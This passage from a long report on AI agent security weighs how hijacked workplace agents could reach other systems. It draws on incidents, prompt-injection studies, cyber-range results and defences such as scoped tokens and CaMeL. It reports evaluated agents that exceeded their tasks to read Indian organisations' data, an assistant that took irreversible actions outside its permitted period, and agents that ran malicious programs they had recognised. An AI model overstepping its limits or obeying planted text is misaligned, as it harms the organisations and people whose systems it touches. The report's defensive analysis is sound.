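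The AI tool gave an outside company a connection to a Vercel employee's work account. People connect AI assistants to their mail and files because an assistant is of little use without them, and each connection adds another company whose security failures can expose the employer. Once the connection was available, the intruder did not need the model to do anything, so a conventional calendar or note-taking app with the same access would have left Vercel equally exposed.

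The breach therefore shows more about how companies adopt AI tools than about how models behave. A single employee can create such a connection without the employer knowing.

### The Salesloft Drift tokens

Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to answer visitors and pass promising ones to the sales staff. It needs access to the company's customer records, which many businesses keep in Salesforce, an online database for sales and support. Salesloft, which owns Drift, held the access tokens for its customers' accounts.

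In August 2025 an intruder used stolen Drift tokens to copy large amounts of data from organisations' Salesforce accounts. Google's threat researchers dated the thefts from 8 to 18 August and counted more than 700 organisations that might be affected. They also found that the intruder had used Drift tokens to read email in a small number of Google work accounts. Salesloft later reported that someone had been in its code-storage account between March and June and had then reached Drift's cloud systems, where the tokens were.

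After copying the customer records, the intruder searched them for passwords, keys to Amazon's cloud service and access tokens for Snowflake, a company that stores large databases. Google's researchers concluded that collecting these credentials was the main purpose. The records can contain credentials because customers who ask for technical help often paste a password or key into the message, and Salesforce keeps the message with the rest of the case.

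Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company and one of the victims, searched its stolen data and found 104 of its access tokens. It replaced them all and saw no sign that anyone had misused them. Companies that searched their records less carefully than the intruder did would have been at greater risk.

The Drift thefts clearly show how an AI tool's access can help an intruder reach systems that contain no AI. They support the part of James White's warning that concerns information, but they are not evidence about the part that might concern the model's skill. The intruder presented the tokens directly to Salesforce and ran ordinary searches. Drift's model took no part, so making it more resistant to planted text would not have prevented the theft. An older chat program with fixed replies and the same tokens would have been just as useful to the intruder.

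They also complicate Segal's claim that the Binance theft is the first large incident to raise the question of what hackers can do with the AI tools that companies use. The Drift breach raised a similar question for hundreds of companies 14 months earlier. Segal's claim is easier to defend if it means that the theft was the first large incident in which intruders worked through an AI tool inside the victim's own network.

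### Catholic Health and Serviceaide

Serviceaide, a California company, sells AI agents for IT support and other office work. In May 2025 it reported that it had exposed the information of 483,126 patients of one of its customers, Catholic Health, a group of hospitals and clinics around Buffalo, New York.

The cause was a database that Serviceaide had left open to the internet between 19 September and 5 November 2024. It held names, dates of birth, and medical and insurance details. For some patients, it also held Social Security numbers or login details. Serviceaide found no evidence that anyone had copied the data, but could not rule it out.

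No hijacked agent was involved. Anyone who found the database could have read it without stealing a token or planting text, and the same mistake by a billing software supplier would have had the same result. The case does support White's narrower point about outside vendors, since a hospital that limited its agent to one physician's daily list would still be exposed if the supplier kept a copy of every patient's details on its own server.

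## Whether a hijacked agent can attack other systems

In the Drift and Binance thefts, there is no evidence that a model did any of the breaking in. But the stronger reading of James White's warning is that an intruder can use the agent's intelligence to attack systems that contain no AI.

An intruder who controls an agent can use it to attack another system only if the agent's connections reach that system, the model has the skill to break into it, and the model complies even though its developer trained it to refuse such work.

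### Reach

If the agent in the invented hospital had only its calendar and email tools, it could do nothing to the controller that unlocks the pharmacy door, however capable its model was. But the agent can also run commands on the scheduling server, so it can try to contact any system that server can reach. That may be only the rota database, or it may be nearly every system in the hospital if the network lets any machine contact any other.

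Planted text can spread beyond the first agent. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) describes how a hijacked AI application uses the connections it already has to other applications and agents, whereas traditional malicious software moves through a network by exploiting flaws or stealing passwords. An email assistant that follows an attacker's text may pass it on to other people's assistants, so one success can compromise several systems. The attacker mainly gains control of more agents this way. A device that can't follow written instructions, such as a door controller, is at risk only if one of those agents has a tool that operates it, as Gemini did with the boiler.

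Stored credentials can extend an agent's reach much further. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) set an attacking agent against a defending one in simulated networks. In one experiment, the attacker got into the files of a management machine that the two agents shared and read the defender's instructions, which contained administrator credentials for the monitoring system and for every machine the defender managed. The attacker used them to bypass the defender's protections entirely. A real intruder would seldom start on a machine it shared with the defender, but the experiment shows how much access an agent's instructions can provide. The attacker needed no help from the defender's model, and the credentials would have worked just as well for a human intruder.

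### Skill in simulated company networks

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures hacking skill with cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model attacks without human help. Unlike simpler tests, which set one puzzle at a time, a range requires the model to chain dozens of steps across several machines, and an early mistake can make all the later steps fail.

AISI's cyber range The Last Ones has 32 steps, from first looking around a company's network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that people would need about 20 hours to finish it. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts and completing 22 steps on average. The network was small and weakly defended.

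*Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of the model completed The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step simulated attack, in six of ten attempts, twice the earlier version's rate. It also took over Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system, in three of ten attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI thinks these abilities increasingly emerge as a by-product of general progress in programming and independent work. If so, a hospital that upgrades its scheduling agent to improve its office work may also make it more capable of attacking other systems.

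AISI then built a much harder range, Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps. It represents a company that does sensitive commercial research and keeps its corporate, management and research systems separate. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists protections including a dedicated computer for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and software that looks for malicious activity on each machine. Unlike the earlier ranges, it had no planted way in. The models started on a computer with a network connection but no company login. AISI gave them only the goal of gaining administrative control of the Windows machines in the research network.

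AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gave the results on 1 December:

| Model | Runs that reached the goal | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The range had taken five months to design, build and secure. All twelve runs succeeded, but with so few runs, the true success rate could be as low as about 78% at the 95% confidence level. The models also did original research during the runs and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges.

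The conditions favoured the models in several ways. AISI had switched off their safeguards. Protective software ran on the machines, but no person or AI responded to its alerts. AISI had also disabled a set of Windows protections that didn't work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked the latest security updates. However, the network had none of the old, forgotten equipment that real organisations accumulate and that would probably have made an intruder's work easier.

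One of these advantages matters less for a hijacked agent. A misconfigured router let AISI's models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the company's outward-facing machines. This makes the test a weaker measure of an attack from the internet, but a hijacked agent is already inside the network and, unlike the models, has valid credentials. However, it would lack the security-testing tools installed on the computer where the models began, because a hospital has no reason to put them on its scheduling server.

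Models have been less successful in tests on real products. The security company Irregular tests whether models can find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Its report *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model succeeded on 39% of hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but that neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite". A model that can take over a well-defended simulated company may still fail against a particular database or door controller.

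OpenAI rates both Astra models "Critical" for hacking ability, and the two sets of results bear on different parts of its definition of that level. A model can qualify by finding and exploiting unknown flaws, including the most severe ones, in many well-defended real systems. It can also qualify by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a broad goal. Zero Energy comes close to testing the broad-goal criterion directly, and AISI considers that its results support the rating. Irregular's results are a reason for more caution about the models' ability to find flaws in real systems.

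### Compliance

AISI switched the safeguards off, so its results do not show whether the same models would attack a network for an intruder in ordinary use. OpenAI reports that when testers tried to talk its models into giving forbidden hacking help, GPT-6 Astra, the more skilled model, refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

It's hard to know what a rate of 91.5% means for a long intrusion. A model may refuse at any of several dozen steps, and one refusal may stop the intrusion. But many steps resemble routine IT work, such as listing the machines on a network or reading a settings file, and a model that refused all of them would be useless to the hospital's own technicians. OpenAI also applies stricter limits to accounts it considers high-risk, but an intruder working through the hospital's agent uses the hospital's account, which presumably has a clean history.

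Researchers have tested whether agents will do harm on the machines where they run. In *The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025), 17 of 18 models ran a malicious program after the researchers misled them. Five of those models ran it even though they had recognised the request as malicious in their reasoning. Those models are now old, but *CARI* (October 2026) found similar behaviour in newer coding agents. It placed harmful requests in the output of failing software tests, which such agents routinely read. Even after a general warning about misleading text, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the harmful action 94.7% of the time, and one running on GPT-5.4-mini did so 66.0% of the time.

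Attacks that strangers have left for agents to find succeed much less often than those in *CARI*. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) replayed 43 such attacks from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, against five models that were current in November. Four never followed the attackers' instructions. The fifth, a small and fast model, followed them about one time in five. Such models are a natural choice for an agent that has to process every incoming message. The difference from the *CARI* results is probably due partly to the choice of models and partly to the care that the *CARI* researchers took over their attacks.

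No agent in these experiments was asked to break into another system. A model that runs one program on its own machine may refuse to carry out a 15-hour campaign against its owner's network, but that refusal may not hinder an intruder who needs it to run only one program.

### Attacks by agents the intruder brought

Agents have already broken into real organisations, but in the clearest cases they belonged to the intruder or a tester. On 14 September 2026 Francisco Pérez Bes, president of Spain's data protection agency, disclosed what the agency regards as the country's first breach of personal data by an AI agent. Muncaster (2026) gives the few available details in *AI Agent Carries Out Multi-Stage Data Theft Attack*. The agent scanned files, which enabled it to log in. It then searched the application for weaknesses without further direction, and those it found let it change personal data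 and open invoices.

Pérez Bes described the agent as an instrument for linking the phases of the attack. Muncaster takes this to mean that an intruder deployed the agent, and nothing in the agency's account suggests that it belonged to the victim. The agency had not named the model or the intruder. Townsend (2026), in *First Agentic AI Data Breach Reported to Spanish Regulator*, writes that the agency was still investigating the reported breach, so parts of the account may change.

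In October, the security start-up Cathedral used its agents to attack Anthropic's systems, with permission, under a programme that invites outsiders to look for weaknesses. Cathedral says its agents got into business systems in under 12 hours. Chowdhary (2026), in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*, reports that the agents got in through ordinary sales, personnel and IT software from other companies, not through Claude. According to Cathedral's draft report, they reached salary details, meeting transcripts and internal messages about Anthropic's advanced models.

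Anthropic confirmed that the agents had entered a limited set of these systems, but said they never reached customers' conversations, source code or the models themselves. It also said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, that it cut off access the same day, and that Cathedral had exaggerated the findings' importance for national security. Both companies have a reputation at stake, and Cathedral was only months old. But both agree that agents entered non-agentic business software at a company with unusual expertise in AI.

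India's national computer emergency response team, CERT-In, issued a notice titled *AI Agents as Attack Vectors* in its *Advisories* on 15 October 2026. The notice describes two kinds of agent, neither of which is the kind its title could suggest, an agent that an Indian company had deployed and lost control of.

Some AI agents have accessed other organisations' systems without being hijacked by an outsider. While AI companies were evaluating them, these agents went beyond their assigned tasks and read the business records of Indian organisations, including personal data, using credentials that the organisations had left exposed. The AI companies disclosed the incidents after internal reviews, and none of the organisations had noticed. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems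 during security evaluations in the summer of 2026, mostly by similarly basic means.

The other agents were freely available hacking tools that criminals used to make money. In that campaign, the time between first access and final damage fell from days to a few hours. The criminals also returned within days to victims who had fixed only part of the problem. CERT-In found conventional weaknesses behind all the incidents.

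Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported on 24 November that it had seen a marked rise since September in attacks that combine ready-made agent software with cheap, capable open models (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). One such tool was reportedly behind an intrusion at the European Commission in October. The centre says the tools make attacks faster, more thorough and cheaper, but give intruders no new abilities. They are also noisy, so defenders who are watching can detect them easily, at least for now.

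### What the victim's agent adds

Because the targets were real, these cases give stronger evidence than any simulation could that AI agents have the skill to attack other systems. They also suggest that an intruder doesn't need the victim's model. An intruder who can get a capable model elsewhere can use that instead, and can choose one that doesn't refuse.

In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, in a laboratory. It used a language model to work out a separate attack for each target. The worm ran on open-weight models, which anyone can download, and used the computing power of the machines it had captured, so no provider could refuse its requests or close its account.

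*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that in fifteen week-long trials on a network of 33 machines, the worm gained elevated access to an average of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4. The researchers had deliberately made the network vulnerable and did not try to hide the worm, so a real network would be harder to take over. The targets included Linux and Windows computers and small connected devices, none of which needed an agent of its own.

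Some simple arithmetic shows why bringing a model is attractive. Once an intruder controls an agent, the chance that the agent can take over another system is

reach × skill × compliance,

where skill means the chance that the model can break into a target it can reach, and compliance means the chance that it agrees to do so. Suppose these are 50%, 40% and 10% (invented figures). The intruder then succeeds 2% of the time. An equally skilled model of the intruder's own that never refuses would succeed 20% of the time, provided that the intruder can work from the agent's position. The agent would still be valuable, since it supplies the reach, but its intelligence would add nothing.

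The hijacked agent and the intruder's own agent have almost opposite strengths:

| | The victim's hijacked agent | The intruder's own agent |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Whatever model the victim chose | The best model the intruder can get |
| Refusals | The developer's training and the provider's checks apply | Few or none, with a suitable open model |
| Tools | Those its job requires | Those the attack requires |
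| Starting point | Inside the network | Usually outside |
| Credentials | Valid, and renewed automatically | None until it finds or steals some |
| Inside knowledge | Mailbox, files and notes from past tasks | What is public or already stolen |
| Appearance in the logs | A familiar account, perhaps behaving oddly | An unfamiliar and often noisy visitor |

An intruder would do best with the victim's access and a model of their own. The Drift thieves came close to this with stolen tokens and ordinary searches. In the hospital, someone who can run commands on the scheduling server could run other software from it, and the scheduling agent's model would no longer matter. Someone who stole only the agent's calendar tokens would gain much less, because those tokens open only calendars.

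The victim's model matters most when the intruder has no direct connection to it. An intruder who can only send the hospital an email has to rely on the agent to work out each later step, with little or no chance to correct it. A long attack is also most likely to fail in this situation, as CAISI's test with the ransom note suggested.

Criminals have tried at least once to use their victims' own AI models in an attack. In August 2025 they tampered with Nx, a popular tool for building software, so that it searched developers' computers for passwords and keys. If it found an AI coding assistant from Anthropic, Google or Amazon on the machine, it prompted the assistant to help with the search. Okta's *The s1ngularity attack* compares this to intruders' older practice of using trusted programs already on a machine because they attract less attention.

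Safety's *Analysing the AI used in the Nx Attack* found that the requests sent to the hijacked assistants were not very effective and that the AI part of the attack often failed, partly because a model doesn't respond the same way every time. Safety and Okta both sell security products, but a vendor would not usually want to make an attack look less impressive, as Safety's finding does. Today's assistants are far more capable, but also better at recognising such requests, so a repeat of the attack could succeed or fail.

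### Why a workplace agent may be a poor weapon

A hospital would have little reason to use the most skilled model available to run its rota. GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, never solved Zero Energy, so an agent running on Sol, or on a small model hosted in the hospital, would probably fail against an equally well-defended network. But GPT-5.5 had already taken over the weakly defended network, and many hospitals' networks may be closer to that one. Skill also gets cheaper quickly. The median cost of solving Zero Energy fell by about 60% from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra.

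Limiting an agent's tools may be a better safeguard than using a weak model. AISI's models could run anything on their own computer for as long as they needed. If the scheduling agent could only restart one job on the server, even GPT-6.2 Astra would have very few ways to attack other systems. But the invented hospital gave its agent a general ability to run commands, because that was easier than listing the ones it would need.

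A long attack should also be easy to notice. Suppose the scheduling agent handles 500 emails a day and uses 4,000 tokens on each, for a total of 2 million tokens a day. Zorz reports that the median run by GPT-6.2 Astra against Zero Energy used 73.1 million, so a similar attack would use more than five weeks' worth of the agent's normal usage in about 15 hours. Anyone who looked at the bill would see it, but someone has to look. Anthropic noticed part of Cathedral's activity, while the organisations in India noticed nothing until the AI companies told them. An attack that uses a key from the agent's mailbox would also be far shorter than one that has to discover a new flaw.

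### The missing test

A proper test of White's stronger claim would use an ordinary workplace agent with its usual model, tools, permissions and provider safeguards. Researchers would place it in a realistic network with active defenders. They would play an intruder who can only email the agent or log in as a clerk, and who wants control of a system that neither the clerk nor the agent has permission to use. They would record separately how often they hijacked the agent, how often it could contact the target, how often it refused and how often it broke in.

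The test would also need comparison runs in which the intruder has the agent's credentials and place in the network but uses a separate model instead of the victim's. If those runs succeeded just as often, the victim's model would add nothing to the attack beyond the agent's access.

Nobody appears to have published a test of whether a hijacked agent can attack other systems. *NetInjectBench* (2026) comes near it with agents that manage network equipment. It plants text in the material these agents read and counts how often they choose an unsafe action, which directly measures whether they comply. The test also covers effects on other systems, since the agents' job is to change equipment that contains no AI. Defences that relied on instructions or on another model reduced the unsafe actions but did not eliminate them. However, the test requires little hacking skill, because an agent that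 misuses a router it already controls does not have to break into anything.

AISI's range has the opposite gap, because it is a demanding test of skill but does not test compliance. The institute could close much of that gap by rerunning Zero Energy with the safeguards on, active defenders, and the model starting as an office assistant that has just opened a stranger's email.

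## Tests of defences, and what governments advise

Defences for AI agents can limit what an agent reaches, what planted text can influence or what leaves the organisation, and they can help staff notice an attack. A useful test reports how many attacks still succeed and also how many legitimate tasks the agent can no longer do, because a defence that stops the agent from acting at all will also have a low attack success rate, as *MetaPermit* (2026) points out.

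### Limiting what an agent can reach

The hypothetical hospital agent reads records through a service account that covers every patient. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) advises against this arrangement because service accounts tend to have long-lived keys and standing permissions that nobody reviews. It recommends a token that specifies the person the agent is working for, the task, the permitted tools and destinations, and an expiry time. An agent that delegates work to another agent could then pass on some of its authority but not add to it.

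Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, built and tested a system of this kind. A separate program checks the token on every request to a tool, without relying on the model's judgement. They simulated an organisation with 8,100 possible actions and assumed that an intruder fully controlled one sub-agent. When the agents shared one broad token, the intruder could take all 8,100 actions. With narrowed tokens, the intruder could take an average of 1.5 actions across 2,000 random cases.

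The large drop follows almost directly from the design, because a token that permits one small job lets an intruder do only that job. Dantuluri and Sundi work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles. They did not measure how often a token would be too narrow for legitimate work. They also found that a stolen token still worked if the thief could also present the agent's proof of identity.

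An expiry time limits how long a stolen token works. The Binance intruders held one for nine days before the theft. If it had expired within an hour, they would have needed another, though they could perhaps have taken it from the same engineer's computer. Permanent keys remain common. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers in which 53% relied on fixed keys or personal access tokens and only 8.5% used OAuth.

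Developers can also give an agent a list of permitted tools, but this limits the agent much less than it appears to. In June 2026, Mellafe Zuvic audited three toolkits: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and one from the payments company Stripe. All three rely on such lists by default and do not authorise individual calls. In the hospital, an agent permitted to "send email" can send a confirmation to a patient, but it can also send a copy of the clinic list to a stranger. The permitted tools are also the same whether a booking clerk or a consultant made the request.

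Mellafe Zuvic wrote a request that a compromised model might make to redirect a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account. LangChain carried it out on a simulated payment system. Mellafe Zuvic's own program, ScopeGate, refused the same request because the account was not on a list the operator had approved beforehand. ScopeGate also refused 48 prepared attempts to get around it and all 29 unauthorised requests from an attacking model that could read each refusal and try again.

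ScopeGate allowed all ten legitimate requests in the test, but with so few, the true rate of wrong refusals could be as high as about 26%. An earlier version let through payments whose "amount" was not a number, so even a simple check can contain mistakes. The evidence that toolkits lack built-in authorisation is stronger than the evidence for ScopeGate as a remedy, because Dantuluri and Sundi independently found none in LangGraph or in two other toolkits, CrewAI and AutoGen.

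### Limits written for each task

Rules like ScopeGate's suit payments, where an operator knows the approved accounts in advance, but they are harder to write for an assistant that could be given almost any task. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (Shavit, 2026) tested having a language model write new limits for each task. Before the agent reads any outside text, the model turns the user's request into a plan that lists the necessary tools, some of the permitted values and sometimes the order of steps. Ordinary code then compares each of the agent's actions with the plan.

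In one test case, a user asks who else is coming to a networking event. The plan contains only calendar and contact look-ups. The event's description contains a planted instruction to email an attacker, but the code blocks the email because the plan does not include sending one.

Shavit, who works for the security company Silverfort, replayed recorded AgentDojo runs of an agent that used GPT-4o, a model from 2024:

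| Check on the agent's actions | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate tasks interrupted |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 45.7% | – |
| Full plan, including the order of steps | 3.3% | 40% |
| Permitted tools and values only, with look-ups of the user's own data exempt | 4.3% | 27.6% |
| The same, with a second model reviewing each objection | Unchanged | 21.1% |
| A model picks the tools before the task starts | 6.5% | No measured loss |

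The paper's summary reports that 4.3% of attacks succeeded and only 8.8% of legitimate tasks were blocked. It counts an attack as stopped if the code merely flagged an action, but leaves flagged legitimate tasks out of the 8.8%. Including them raises the figure to 27.6%.

Picking the tools in advance is the cheapest method in the table, and it does nearly as well as the others. Most of the protection comes from removing the email tool from tasks that don't need it. The method would help the hospital less, because nearly all of its agent's tasks end with an email.

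The exemption for look-ups also suits a personal assistant better than a hospital's agent. Shavit reasons that reading does no harm unless the agent then writes or sends something, which is true when users are allowed to see everything the agent reads. The hospital's agent can open records that the clerk asking the question is not allowed to see, so the hospital would have to check those look-ups too.

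A replay cannot show whether the agent would have found another way to do what the attacker wanted. Shavit also ran a small live trial with a current model, but no attack worked even without the plan, so the trial could not show whether the defence prevents attacks.

### Limiting what planted text can influence

A developer can filter suspicious text before the model reads it, mark outside text so that the model treats it with caution, or train the model to ignore instructions in that text. Filters that did well on fixed tests have generally done worse against attackers who adapted to them. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) notes that defences based on prompts or training offer no formal guarantee and remain vulnerable to such attackers.

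CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, limits what an attack can do without having to recognise it. One model sees only the user's request and a description of the tools, and writes a short program that sets out every step. A second model reads emails and other untrusted text but has no tools, so it can only return information such as a date. Planted text may therefore give the program a wrong date, but it cannot add a step. A third component runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and can refuse to send private data to someone who isn't entitled to it.

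In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL on a version of AgentDojo that divides each task among several agents. Across five models, each tested on 949 attacked tasks, the average attack success rate fell from 12.9% to 0.2%. Most of the improvement came from older models. GPT-4.1's rate fell from 36.1% to 0.5%, while Claude Fable 5 started at 1.5% and GPT-5.5 at zero.

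On a separate set of 112 industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL reduced the share that agents completed by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Most failures occurred when a task turned out, partway through, to need a step that the program did not contain. In several others, data for the requested period were missing, a sub-agent returned data for a nearby period instead, and the program continued regardless.

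The hospital agent would meet the first problem whenever a patient's record showed that she needed a scan before her appointment, because the program has to include that possibility before anything opens the record. A hospital knows most of the complications that arise in booking and could write them into the program, but a general office assistant would have no such list of complications.

All the attacks that still worked against CaMeL crossed from one agent to another. In a demonstration by Peters-Gill and colleagues, a user asked a group of agents to summarise some job applications and send the summary to a colleague. One agent took the applications from a database that contained planted text and included that text in its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. When the researchers made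 the agents pass outside text separately, as data, no attacks succeeded, but the agents' completion rate on the maintenance tasks fell by another 3.2 percentage points.

One of CaMeL's original designers co-wrote this test. It also used a fixed set of attacks, and according to the paper, GPT-5.5's result of zero without CaMeL doesn't prove that the model would resist stronger, adaptive ones. CaMeL's near-zero result is better supported because rewording the planted text gives it no new way to add a step to the agent's program. However, the current software can lose track of some outside data, and planted text can still affect which of the program's existing steps the agent takes.

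Both CaMeL and the plans that Shavit tested assume that the request comes from someone the organisation trusts, but much of the hospital agent's work starts with an email from a stranger, who may not be a patient. The hospital would have to write a few fixed programs itself, for example to move, cancel or confirm an appointment, and use the email only to choose among them and supply the details. This would be considerably safer, but the agent would do little more than an online form does.

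### Limiting what can leave

An organisation can block an agent from contacting any destination it hasn't approved. This works well for an agent that uses three or four internal services. The scheduling agent writes to thousands of patients, so the hospital would need a finer check, such as whether the address belongs to the patient whose record the message uses.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers designers a simpler test. Until someone can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should be able to do at most two of these three things in one session: process untrusted input, access sensitive systems or private data, and change things or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should not act without supervision, usually from a person who approves its actions. The rule extends Willison's lethal trifecta to cover attacks that send nothing out, such as planted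 text that leads an agent to cancel a clinic's appointments.

The hospital agent has all three properties, and accepting requests only from staff would defeat much of its purpose. The hospital could instead have a person approve every outgoing message. If the agent sent 500 messages a day and each took 30 seconds to check, the reviewer would spend more than four hours a day on them.

Meta gives examples of the rule but no test results, and acknowledges its limits. People may approve a warning without reading it, and approval is impractical for background processes. The rule does not protect against an agent's own mistakes or excessive permissions. It also applies to one session at a time, so text planted in an agent's stored memory could affect a later session that seems to satisfy the rule.

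OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) adds that approving an outgoing message does not stop data the agent has already read from leaving by another permitted route. Approval is most useful for irreversible actions. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an AI assistant in Australia that booked gym classes outside the permitted period and removed another customer from a waiting list, which it could not undo. There was no sign of a hijacking, but a hospital's scheduling agent could do the same to a patient waiting for an operation.

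### Noticing an attack

The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) suggests monitoring agents live, raising alerts for unusual behaviour and having a way to halt them. Alerts often depend on a detector that learns what normal activity looks like. Shavit tested several such detectors on simulated users whose agents made about 50 tool calls in a session. When set to give false alarms 5% of the time, the detectors caught only 7–12% of hijackings, probably because a hijacking changed too few calls to stand out.

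The task plans did much better, catching 76% of the hijackings in the same test. An action outside the plan is suspicious even if it looks ordinary, and each refusal could also alert staff to block the sender. A hospital would still need to keep false alarms low. If its system wrongly flagged 5% of 500 emails a day, staff would have 25 false alarms to investigate each day, and they might soon stop looking closely.

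Logs help after an attack if they show who did what. *AI Identity* (2026) describes tokens that record the user and the agent separately, so an investigator can tell whether a physician or an agent acting for the physician took an action. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that agents produce very large and repetitive logs, in which important events are hard to find. It also advises that agents be unable to alter the logs.

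### Nine agents at a healthcare company

*Caging the Agents*, which Saikat Maiti published in March 2026, is the closest to a field report from medicine. It describes nine OpenClaw agents running on Claude models at a healthcare technology company whose subsidiaries serve large hospital networks.

The design has four layers. Each agent runs in a sealed environment that limits what its commands can affect. A separate program holds the keys to other services and adds them to approved requests, so the agent never sees them. The network blocks destinations not on the agent's approved list. Labels mark text the model should distrust. Maiti considers the labels the weakest layer because they depend on the model following instructions.

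The paper's summary describes this architecture as deployed, but its detailed history calls the full version the current "migration target". By 9 March the agents' machines had a firewall, records of outgoing connections and a filter on web addresses, and the agents had written rules against obeying planted text. The sealed environments, the separate key-holding program and the per-agent lists of destinations were not yet in place.

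On 11 March another AI agent audited the nine machines and found four serious problems on three of them. One machine had 12 keys in a file that passed them to other programs, and two had files of stored keys that any user of the machine could read. The company fixed all four serious problems the same day, but four medium-severity problems remained open on two of the three machines. The other six machines had nothing above low severity.

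Nobody appears to have attacked the agents to test the defences. Maiti compares the design on paper with eleven case studies from another team's experiments. The paper refers to a 90-day deployment, but its dated stages cover only 36 days. It is therefore better evidence that the problem exists than that the defences work. Agents at a company that handles patient information had keys stored where an intruder could easily have taken them. The audit also created a new target, because the auditing agent can log in to every machine.

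### The five-country guidance

On 1 May 2026 CISA (2026), the US government's cybersecurity agency, announced *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, the guidance it wrote with the Australian Cyber Security Centre and their partners. According to Mayer Brown's *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026), it is the five countries' first cybersecurity guidance specifically about agents. It sorts the risks into five categories:

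- Privilege: an agent has more access than it needs, or someone steals its identity.
- Design and configuration: a poor set-up leaves gaps, for instance by checking permissions only when the agent starts.
- Behaviour: an agent pursues its goal in a harmful way, such as turning off security updates to keep a server running.
- Structure: a fault or compromise spreads through connected agents and tools.
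- Accountability: nobody can work out which agent or decision caused an outcome.

Its main example of excessive privilege is an agent that handles purchasing. To avoid delays, an organisation gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and never reviews those permissions. Other agents come to rely on its output. An intruder then compromises a minor tool the agent uses and can change contracts and approve payments without setting off an alert.

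The advice is that organisations should never give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and should "only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". This is probably stricter than most organisations would expect. Taken literally, it rules out the hospital's scheduling agent, because even a list of appointments can reveal that someone is seeing a cancer specialist.

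The rest of the document is less absolute. It recommends human approval before an agent deletes critical records or sends data out, and fresh credentials for each high-impact action. An agent limited to low-risk work would seldom need either, so the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners seem to be recommending a cautious start while also offering controls for organisations that go further. They say that designers, not the agent, must decide when the agent needs approval.

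The guidance cites mostly security frameworks and other official advice, and no incidents, attack tests or success rates. It acknowledges that current methods of evaluating agents only partly capture real conditions. Its recommendations are therefore expert judgement, much of it carried over from ordinary computer security. The experiments on narrowed tokens and task plans support some of these recommendations, but the guidance offers no way to tell which of its many controls matter most.

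### The "minimum necessary" rule

American hospitals also have a legal reason to limit an agent's access. The Privacy Rule under HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, requires them to make reasonable efforts to limit the patient information they use, disclose or request to the minimum necessary for the purpose. A hospital must identify which groups of staff need which categories of information, and restrict each group's access to those categories. The requirement applies to a hospital's internal use of records and to vendors that handle patient information for it, but not when the hospital sends records to another provider for treatment or gives patients their own records.

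The rule was written for people, so applying it to an agent takes some interpretation. *Caging the Agents* summarises HIPAA's separate Security Rule as covering access by software as well as by people. The paper found no official guidance on autonomous agents in healthcare. The most natural reading of the rule is that a hospital should define an agent's role as it would a booking clerk's.

A scheduling agent needs a patient's name, contact details, type of appointment and any preparation required. It has no obvious need for therapy notes or a full medical history, so giving its service account access to complete records would be hard to justify. Access to booking details for all 60,000 patients might still be reasonable, since any of them could write in. Suppose a full record contains 200 items and booking requires eight. An intruder who controlled the agent could still read data on every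 patient, but only 4% of the items in each record. Those items would include the contact details and appointment dates a fraudster would find most useful.

### What narrow access costs

Limits like these may remove the reason for having an agent. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) observes that agents are valuable because they work flexibly, which tempts developers to give them many tools and broad credentials from the start. The test results support this objection. A plan that interrupts 40% of legitimate tasks would be intolerable in a busy clinic, and CaMeL reduces performance mainly on tasks with an unexpected step, where an agent should be most helpful.

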